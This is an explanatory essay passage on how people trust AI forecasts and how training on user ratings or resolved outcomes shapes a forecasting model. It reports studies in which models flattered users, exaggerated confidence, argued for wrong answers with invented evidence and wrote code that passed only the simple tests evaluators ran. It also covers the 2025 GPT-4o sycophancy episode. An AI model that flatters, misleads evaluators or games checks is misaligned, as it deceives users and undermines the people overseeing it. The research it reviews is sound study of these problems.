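Most of the AI users in Ming's pilot relied heavily on the model, but people can also trust an AI too little. In August 2024, researchers showed 1,800 Americans with investing experience a forecast that the S&P 500 share index would rise by 5% over the next year. Everyone read the same forecast and the same reason for it, but some read that it came from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, some that the analysts had used advanced AI tools, and some that it came from an AI model alone. Participants gave their own forecasts before and after reading it, and the five closest earned a bonus.

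Participants had expected a rise of 8.3% on average. Those who read that AI was involved moved less towards the 5% forecast and found it less credible. The version with AI alone also did not name a famous bank, so the fairest comparison is between the two Goldman Sachs versions, where mentioning AI still made the analysts less persuasive.

In a follow-up with 600 people, naming ChatGPT as the source didn't reduce the distrust and may have increased it. Another 600 people saw the forecast before learning its source, and they found it less credible once they knew that an AI had made it. The more receptive groups included women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI.

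This kind of distrust doesn't protect people from bad forecasts, because an investor who distrusts all AI forecasts equally is as likely to ignore a good one as a bad one.

Psychologists call such distrust algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues made the idea well known with experiments in which people watched an algorithm make forecasts. After seeing it make mistakes, many people preferred a human forecaster, even one who made bigger mistakes. The investors hadn't seen the AI make any mistakes, so their distrust must have had another cause.

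Other research has found the opposite tendency, often called algorithm appreciation. A 2020 review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley reports that people tend to trust machines more on technical tasks that involve a lot of data, and that they often follow a machine that seems highly intelligent even when it is faulty. People are therefore most likely to show appreciation when the task looks like calculation and they have not seen the machine fail. They are more likely to show aversion after seeing it make a mistake, on personal matters, or when the alternative is a respected human expert.

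*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey in Britain, reports fairly high trust in AI answers overall, but less trust in answers about personal relationships, where 38% of people had at least some trust. Regular use of AI predicted trust better than anything else. People who use AI often may have learned that it is reliable, or people who trust it may use it more.

Users may be especially quick to accept an AI's claim about them if it is flattering. In an interview for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a participant who knew very little about AI considered a chatbot that praised its user excessively. They admitted they would immediately believe they were in the top 1–2% of people, without any real evidence. One interview can't show how common this is, but a user who asks an AI whether their new business will succeed is in a similar position.

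### Learning from an AI's mistakes

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Participants took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. The quiz mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts, and the results reported here combine all three. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the partner would argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

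People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose by 12 points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15 when it argued for a wrong one. Participants rejected many of the wrong answers Claude argued for, but mostly because they would have got those questions right anyway.

By the tenth question of the quiz, participants were about 14 percentage points less likely than at the first to go along with Claude when it was wrong, while their agreement with its correct answers hardly changed. One reason may be that they caught it making mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that after participants had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they went along with Claude fell from 73% to 60%. Catching a human partner in the same way made almost no difference.

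This resembles algorithm aversion, although participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI. The suspicion was justified here, since the partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time. But people could catch Claude arguing for a wrong answer only when they already knew the right one, and a user who asks for a forecast doesn't yet know it.

Liu and colleagues also looked for what made Claude persuasive. Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than the human partners did, and partners who used more of these words got more agreement. This fits the confidence heuristic, but the researchers didn't vary the wording themselves, so something else in Claude's style could be responsible.

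### Confidence in answers that can be checked

In the remaining experiments, people judged factual answers, so the researchers could immediately compare people's trust with the truth. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

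The researchers compared the model's internal probabilities with people's estimates of its accuracy. The calibration gap is the difference in how reliable the two were, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. People did worse on both measures. They overestimated the AI's accuracy when they read its normal explanations, which didn't show its uncertainty.

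Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The tournament raters had also favoured length, but they were experienced forecasters judging human writing. The same tendency among ordinary people reading AI text makes it more likely that users of AI forecasts share it.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to begin with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as a statement of uncertainty when confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed. People can therefore judge AI answers better when the wording accurately reflects the model's confidence.

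The wording of commercial chatbots' answers doesn't reliably show whether they are correct. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) examined how five commercial models express confidence in words. Confident wording went with correct answers in some models and with wrong answers in others. The paper also cites a *Columbia Journalism Review* test that asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

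The remedy is harder to apply to forecasts because they already include a probability. Factual answers usually don't, so adding one gives the user new information. With a forecast, the user needs to know whether a "70%" from this system can be trusted. The model's confidence in that number helps only if its more confident forecasts have been more accurate, which developers can learn only by checking outcomes.

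### What happens when AI shows its uncertainty

Several experiments from 2026 tested other ways of showing uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an AI answer, which was right half the time, and participants could search the web or follow links to check it. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the less certain words shaded in red.

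The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays made people less sure of their own answers without making them agree more. People who saw a score for each step also checked less themselves, running fewer searches and visiting the links less often. No display reliably improved accuracy.

The step-by-step scores may have felt like a check that somebody had already done. An AI forecasting assistant could easily have the same effect by giving a probability for each stage of a scenario. A user who sees five percentages may feel less need to look up the base rate or a market price, even though all five come from the system the user is trying to check.

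In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 people. Participants saw a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, usually with a sign of its confidence or sources, such as a percentage, a label or cautious wording. These signs had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were wary of medical answers whichever sign they saw.

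People can reasonably stop relying on a confidence label once they know the truth. But someone using a forecast has to decide what to do before then, while the label still influences them.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that many people would also misread such a label. Some took "85% confidence" to mean the answer had an 85% chance of being correct. Others thought 85% of the answer was correct, or that 85% of it came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had double-checked its work, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. These misunderstandings resemble the ones about rain. They would be more likely if a forecast came with its own confidence score, because it would show two percentages that mean different things.

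People may need help checking forecasts more than they need another number. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long AI answer, explains the problem with each and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, users checked answers more efficiently with this tool than with ordinary confidence markings, and found the work less demanding. The study was small, and its users were checking facts, not forecasts. A similar tool for forecasts could help people check last month's inflation figure in a rationale, but not whether 70% was the right probability to infer from it.

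*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that users can't easily judge an AI forecaster from single probabilities. It suggests letting them compare its forecasts with market prices, or answer questions the AI has already answered and compare their guesses with its answers. Users could spot a forecaster that is as bad as the flawed assistant after a few such comparisons, but they would still need dozens of outcomes to tell forecaster A from forecaster B.

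## Training on user ratings: what the feedback rewards

When a user clicks thumbs-up or picks the better of two answers, the AI company can use that choice to train its next model. This is called preference training, and its usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It will make an AI forecasting assistant more accurate if users tend to choose accurate forecasts, but if they tend to choose long, confident or flattering ones, the assistant will learn to write those instead.

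### How a click changes the model

Preference training starts with a model that can already answer questions. The company shows people two answers to the same question and records which one they choose. Training needs far more judgments than people can provide, so the company uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. In the standard version, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will choose the higher-scoring one. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% for each answer, and a one-point gap raises it to about 73% for the higher-scoring answer.

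The assistant then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. In practice, companies combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Training usually rewards higher scores and penalizes departures from the original model. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

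Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an assistant asked about it is equally likely to answer 70% or 90%. If raters choose the 90% answer 55% of the time, the reward model will score that answer about 0.2 points higher. Training with β = 5 will then raise the share of answers that overstate the chance from 50% to about 73%, and training with β = 20 will raise it to about 98%.

The size of the change also depends on how much the model's answers varied before training. If the assistant had given a forecast of 90% in 1% of its answers, training with β = 5 would raise that share to only 2.7%. Training may change forecasts more than simple facts, because a model that always names the same capital for France may give a different probability each time someone asks about an election.

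### A rating that comes before the outcome

A user who asks in March about an event in June will normally rate the answer in March, before knowing the outcome. A paid rater working through a batch of answers doesn't know the outcome either. Both can rate an answer only on how it is written, how plausible it seems, and how well it fits what they already think or hope.

Plausibility gives raters some evidence of a forecast's quality. A rater may notice that a rationale gets last month's inflation figure wrong, or that its arguments support a much lower number than the one it ends with. But when one answer is 70% and the other is 90%, and both come with sensible reasons, the rater has little evidence about which is better, and the reward model will learn from whatever decides the choice.

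### Choosing the best-rated of 16 answers

The tournament data give a rough idea of how much an assistant could learn about accuracy from ratings. Suppose it writes 16 answers to a question and the company keeps the one with the highest rating. Companies use this method to choose which answer a user sees and which examples to use for further training.

If ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 will average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If another trait also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of *r* with the ratings, the top-rated answer will average 1.77 × *r* standard deviations above the mean on that trait. The table applies this to the correlations that Karvetski and colleagues found, with length measured by the square root of the word count. The last column shows where an answer with that average would rank on the trait among all the answers.

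| Trait | Correlation with ratings | Average rise (standard deviations) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ACE | 0.07 | 0.12 | 55th |
| Accuracy, Team Dynamics | 0.19 | 0.34 | 63rd |
| Length, Team Dynamics | 0.53 | 0.94 | 83rd |
| Length, ACE | 0.62 | 1.1 | 86th |

Based on the ACE figures, length rises almost nine times as much as accuracy. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 16 would increase both gains by more than 80% without changing the ratio between them.

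Accuracy improves in every case, so this kind of training would make the forecasts slightly better, but it would also make the answers much longer. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers, so users' trust could grow faster than the forecasts' accuracy.

The comparison is slightly biased against accuracy, because luck affects how a forecast turns out but not how long its rationale is. Forecasters' accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and even choosing forecasts on that basis would improve accuracy by only 0.23 standard deviations.

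The most important assumption is that people would rate AI answers the way they rated human rationales. They may not, because AI systems write differently and users can see the probability.

The tournament forecasts also came from many people, who often disagreed widely. Sixteen answers from one model may all lie between 68% and 72%, and choosing among them would then hardly affect accuracy, although their lengths could still vary a lot. The straight-line relationship between ratings and accuracy is also doubtful. In ACE, higher ratings went with better accuracy only among the lowest-rated third of rationales. The best-rated of 16 answers will almost never come from that third, so choosing from more answers would soon stop helping.

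Using average ratings is easier to defend, because a reward model learns from many people's choices and much of their disagreement cancels out. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Meta's chat characters, having three people judge each pair of answers. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair predicted unanimous choices about 71% of the time, the same as models trained only on unanimous choices.

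But averaging ratings doesn't remove a preference that most raters share. Karvetski and colleagues could predict the tournament's ratings from length and reasoning patterns with a correlation of 0.74, whereas their composite correlated at only 0.23 with accuracy. A reward model would probably also learn what readers like much more easily than which forecasts are accurate.

### Confidence and length in reward models

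Tests of real reward models have found a bias towards confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to answers from a standard set of comparisons. When two answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the higher confidence score, even if the original comparison had rejected that answer.

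Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. Models with preference training mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale, while versions without it gave a wider range. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right only 79% of the time. The paper suggests that preference training may contribute to this overconfidence if users like confident answers, but it didn't test that explanation.

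A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated. Ordinary preference training reduced calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons for Llama 3 8B, one of the models Leng and colleagues trained. Accuracy rose in all nine, so high confidence was easier to justify.

Developers can also correct the bias. In one of Leng and colleagues' methods, the reward model scores the answer without its stated confidence. Training then rewards high confidence if that score is above the recent average and penalizes it if the score is below. On school mathematics problems that the model solved step by step, this reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.15. But for a forecasting assistant, the method would work only if the reward model already scored good forecasts higher than bad ones. Otherwise, it would teach the assistant to be confident whenever its rationale was appealing.

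Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

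Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding and removing the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to hedging. After this change, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't.

Their results on length are a reason not to rely too much on the calculation above. They compared correct solutions to mathematics problems, in short and long versions, with wrong solutions. An older reward model scored the long versions higher, but several newer ones scored them lower, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the bias towards length. Nie and colleagues also discard comparisons in which one answer is much longer than the other. So an assistant trained today might not produce longer forecasts, even if its users like them.

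Some preference data even favour hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which the AI model GPT-4V rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. The hedges in the image dataset included words such as "likely" and "suggests", which describe the evidence, while Fein and colleagues used a phrase that describes the speaker's own doubt. Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but accepted advisers who called an event "more likely". The judge in the image dataset was an AI, so that result may not reflect what human raters prefer.

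### When people approve wrong answers

A biased reward model matters less if people can still spot bad answers after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge an AI's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI chose one and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

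The researchers compared the AI before and after preference training. They tried two reward models, one based on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall and how often they approved the AI's wrong answers.

| Reward model | Evaluators wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
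|---|---|---|
| General preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Judgments of similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |

With either reward model, the evaluators approved more answers after training, but the AI was hardly more accurate. In the second case, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The AI had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments.

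The result was similar for programming, although the reward was a stand-in for human judgment. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the AI when its programs passed the two simplest tests. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program. They were wrong 31% of the time about programs the AI wrote before this training and 46% of the time about those it wrote afterward.

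This study is the closest available parallel to rating a forecast, because the evaluators had to judge an argument without enough time to check it. It also gives reason to doubt that paying raters for accuracy would solve the problem. But the models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had only three minutes for a passage several thousand words long. A forecast also has no answer hidden in a passage, so an assistant would have to mislead people in other ways, such as leaving out the base rate or describing one scenario vividly.

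### Forecasts that users want to hear

Raters may also reward an assistant for agreeing with them. Researchers call an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree too readily sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied it in personal advice by giving 11 AI models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

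In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to a version that didn't. People with the agreeable version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. An experiment with 804 people who read about imaginary conflicts had similar results. The version of the work published in *Science* in 2026 included a third experiment and a total of 2,405 people.

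Nobody in these experiments rated a probability, but answering many personal questions requires a forecast, such as whether a former partner will come back or a new restaurant will survive its first year. If a hopeful restaurant owner would rate an answer of 80% more highly than an honest answer of 40%, training on such ratings would push the assistant towards saying 80%.

In tests on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored answers that agreed with a user's false belief higher than answers that corrected it. The size of this bias predicted whether optimising for the reward would make the assistant more sycophantic. They propose lowering the scores of agreeable answers just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

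Users can check for this problem before the outcome is known by asking the same question in a new conversation as though they hoped for the opposite result. If the probability changes a lot, the assistant is probably responding to their hopes.

### Feedback from live users

In April 2025, OpenAI saw how training on user ratings can affect a model's behavior when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

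OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. The same user preferences had influenced both the training and the trial, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. In the company's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user clicks had probably made the shift larger. It also considers the clicks generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

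OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and block a model's release over problems with its behaviour, even if users liked it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Meta had similar difficulties with a reward model trained on a million conversations to predict when users would react with a "love" emoji. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the model gave high scores to warm, emotional messages and farewells but was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

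Nie and colleagues found that whether users click thumbs-up also depends on when an answer comes in the conversation. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a character's clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. This could hurt a forecasting assistant, which may need to ask what a user means by a restaurant doing "well" before it can give a probability that anyone could score.

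Meta's developers also found that they could optimize too heavily for a reward model's scores. The reward model for user conversations predicted that the twelfth version of the characters would win 70.7% of comparisons. But a second reward model, for conversations inside the company, predicted 43.7%, and one measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning. They rely mainly on trained annotators, and use predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose which answers to train on. Their goal is engaging conversation, not accuracy, so these changes don't show how to train a good forecaster.

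### How far the evidence applies to forecasts

No published study appears to have trained a forecasting assistant on user ratings and then scored its forecasts. The claim that such training rewards the wrong things is therefore inferred from studies of human forecasts and of other kinds of AI answers.

The inference that user ratings reward style is strong, because tournament ratings, tests of reward models and live feedback all show that people's choices depend heavily on features other than accuracy. The inference is moderately strong for confident wording and agreement with the user. Both biases appear in several models, but developers now know about them and can partly correct them.

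The evidence that ratings would make the probabilities themselves too extreme is weaker, because the experiments by Price and Stone and by Gaertig and Simmons had conflicting results. If users dislike only an unsure manner, the assistant could learn to state its actual estimate, such as 60%, in a firm tone, which would do no harm.

People can also respond sensibly to hedging. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to an AI's wrong answers. People's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers didn't change significantly. But when the AI chose when to hedge, it also hedged some correct answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Hedging only the wrong answers requires knowing which ones are wrong, and nobody knows that when a forecast is made.

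The claim that preference training makes forecasts less accurate overall has the weakest support. Ratings had a small positive correlation with accuracy in both tournament datasets, and companies also reward models for correct answers. The best forecasting systems match top human forecasters, although they generally run on commercial models, whose developers commonly use preference training. But many of these systems correct the model's probabilities afterwards, so their results don't show how well calibrated an ordinary chatbot's answers are.

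### Expert raters and returning users

Having skilled forecasters do the rating instead of ordinary users might not help much, because the tournament raters were experienced forecasters and their ratings were still a weak guide to accuracy. Experts might do better if they saw the probability and compared it with their own forecast or a market price, since they could then give a lower rating to a forecast of 90% that should be 70%.

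Another option is to replace the raters with the composite score that Karvetski and colleagues built from reasoning patterns. In the ACE data, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers would improve accuracy by about 0.41 standard deviations, more than three times the gain from the human ratings. But an assistant trained to raise this score could learn to mention base rates and time limits without using them to improve its forecasts, as some of the tournament's trained forecasters may have done.

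Companies could also reward long-term satisfaction instead of immediate clicks. The best argument for this is that returning users may have seen some forecasts fail. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the AI that flattered them. Returning users would also probably notice only large errors, so an assistant that answers 90% when it should answer 70% could keep them for years.

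## Training on resolved outcomes: what it changes and what it leaves alone

Users may never notice that an assistant says 90% when it should say 70%, but a program that scores thousands of its forecasts will. Outcome-based training uses those scores, instead of users' ratings, to change the model. A typical version has five steps:

1. Developers choose a question that has already resolved, such as whether a company was sold by the end of June, and pick a date before anyone knew the answer.
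2. They give the model the question and some news from before that date. They try to use events more recent than the model's training data, so that it can't remember the outcome.
3. The model writes some reasoning and a probability. It does this several times, and the probabilities usually differ.
4. A program compares each probability with the outcome and calculates a reward.
5. The training process makes answers like the better-rewarded ones more likely, and the developers move on to the next question.

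A user would need about 57 outcomes to reliably tell forecaster A from forecaster B. That is a lot to collect one question at a time, but a training run can use tens of thousands.

### Choosing the reward

Suppose a model correctly estimates that an event has a 70% chance of happening. An obvious reward is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% then earns 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A forecast of 100% earns 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.70. The average for any forecast *p* is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so a higher forecast always earns a higher average reward, and the model learns to exaggerate.

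The usual alternative is the negative of the Brier score, which here averages −0.21 − (*p* − 0.7)². The average is −0.21 if the model says 70% and −0.30 if it says 100%, so the model does best by stating its actual estimate. The same is true under any proper scoring rule.

Open-ended questions need a further adjustment. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives one name and a probability *q* that the name is right. In their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the model gets 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct name and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the name has a chance *c* of being right, the model gets its best average score, *c*², by stating *c*.

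Under this score, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average when the model states 10%, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0. Guessing added so little that a model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for a correct name, which raises the average for the 10% guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by stating its real one. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. When they rewarded only correct names, the probabilities became so poor that the model would have scored better by always stating 0%.

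### What the experiments found

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by commercial standards. The training used 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 program-generated ones. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used live questions instead. Its three models each forecast 500 events a day for eight days, and a program looked up the outcomes the next evening. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model to search for news itself and to forecast each event on several dates.

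The table shows results before and after training. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training questions | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | about 110,000 | – | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | about 54,000 | 36% → 43% | improved | improved |
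| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | up to 4,000 | improved | improved | improved |
| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 | 41.6% → 50.5% | 0.731 → 0.626 | – |

The rows can't be compared directly because they use different questions. The scoring also differs, since Ye and colleagues add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which gives scores from 0 to 2. The accuracy figures for OpenForecaster come from 207 questions that also guided its design, so they may overstate its accuracy. On 302 questions that its developers set aside, the trained model was right 33% of the time.

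Training produced moderate gains in all four experiments. On Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions, Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. Some of that improvement came from combining seven answers to each question, which would probably have helped the untrained model too. In a simulation, the trained model made $52 profit on $433 of bets, almost entirely in markets priced between 40% and 60%. It may therefore have picked up something the market missed, even though its forecasts were worse overall than the market's.

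Ye and colleagues tested separately whether training improved how a model finds evidence and how it turns that evidence into probabilities. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. The articles found after training improved all of these models' Brier scores, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, and with no articles it still scored 0.035 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better probabilities, which is also the part that users find hardest to judge.

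The trained model nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger commercial model, on the same questions (0.626 against 0.624). Training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most with early forecasts. It improved the score by 0.072 when the outcome was more than two weeks away, but by only 0.017 within the last three days.

The benefits did not always carry over to other tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that training on open questions alone didn't improve yes/no forecasts, and that training on yes/no questions did little for open ones. OpenForecaster's answers became more consistent overall, but less consistent on the check that is easiest for users to run, which compares its forecasts for an event and for its opposite.

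When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training method to their own model, its Brier score got worse on one set of questions (0.731 to 0.765) and better on another (0.612 to 0.583). They suggest that the model had learned to forecast from articles it was given, so it searched less when it had to find its own. They were testing a rival method, which its developers might have set up differently, but the explanation is plausible.

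### How training can drift to 0% and 100%

Even with the Brier score as the reward, models can learn to exaggerate their confidence because of how GRPO, a popular training method, adjusts rewards. For a group of answers to the same question, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale.

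Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the group contains two answers, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.09 and −0.01. If it doesn't, they are −0.49 and −0.81. The table shows how the 90% answer fares under each step.

| Treatment of the 90% answer | Event happens (7 in 10) | Event doesn't happen (3 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
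| Then divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The first step correctly discourages the 90% answer, but the second encourages it, because the division makes a small gain count as much as a large loss. A user who counted how often each forecaster came out ahead, and ignored by how much, would make the same mistake. An answer of 100% would beat 90% in the same way, so the forecasts keep moving towards the extremes.

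Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a model to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, rewarding it with another proper score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The model's calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

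In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts made after standard GRPO training were in the ranges 0–10% and 90–100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share in those ranges fell to 7.9%. Extreme forecasts aren't always wrong, since some events are nearly certain. But one rationale concluded that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", and a forecast should be below 100% if something may be missing from the reasoning behind it.

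Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger model, although their analysis shows that the division can also make forecasts too cautious when a question has more than two possible answers. Both Ye's team and Chandak's team removed the division, which is simple to do. The drift of forecasts to extremes is therefore an avoidable fault of one training method, unlike the bias towards confidence that can come from raters.

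### Luck, linked events and missing outcomes

A single outcome is a poor training signal. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so training on outcomes alone may reinforce shortcuts. Luck mostly cancels out over thousands of questions, but less so for unusual subjects, where the model may train on only a handful of outcomes.

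This is one reason Chandak and colleagues preferred open questions. Someone with no idea can answer a yes/no question correctly half the time, but will rarely guess a prime minister's name. But questions written from news reports can contain their own answers. More than 40% of those their program selected did, and training on the raw questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer instead of predicting it.

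Several forecasts about the same event also provide less evidence than the same number about separate events. Ye and colleagues had 3,965 combinations of event and date to train on, but only 1,028 events. If one event ends in a surprise, all the forecasts about it push the model in the same misleading direction. Repeating questions during training can also cause problems. Turtel and colleagues showed each question only once, in date order, because a model that saw the questions again began to learn their outcomes. Chandak and colleagues trained on their questions five times and their model still got better at forecasting later events, so the risk probably depends on the questions and the training method.

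Developers can't wait years for an answer, so they train on questions that resolve quickly. The live questions used by Han and colleagues were due to resolve within a day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Success on such questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast how many colds Americans will catch in 2040. The models in that study could also look up prediction-market prices while searching, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy them, which wouldn't help a user whose question has no market.

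Some questions never produce a usable outcome. Over five days, Han and colleagues' program couldn't find an answer to about 36% of the questions at the scheduled time, and it discarded them. Discarding questions biases the training if the missing outcomes aren't typical, and often they won't be. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening, and the program can confirm 90% of those that happen but only 50% of those that don't. It will keep 27 that happened and 35 that didn't. A model trained to score as well as possible on these questions will forecast 44% when it should forecast 30%. A proper score can't correct this, because it trains the model to match the frequencies in the questions that remain.

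To reduce this kind of bias in their test, Turtel and colleagues used only questions whose scheduled closing date had already passed, so that early resolution couldn't give away the answer.

A forecast can also change the outcome it is scored on. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem for systems that people use. If a popular assistant forecasts a shortage of some medicine and people rush to buy it, their buying can cause the shortage, and the assistant will then score well. The experiments described here avoided this problem because hardly anyone acted on their models' forecasts.

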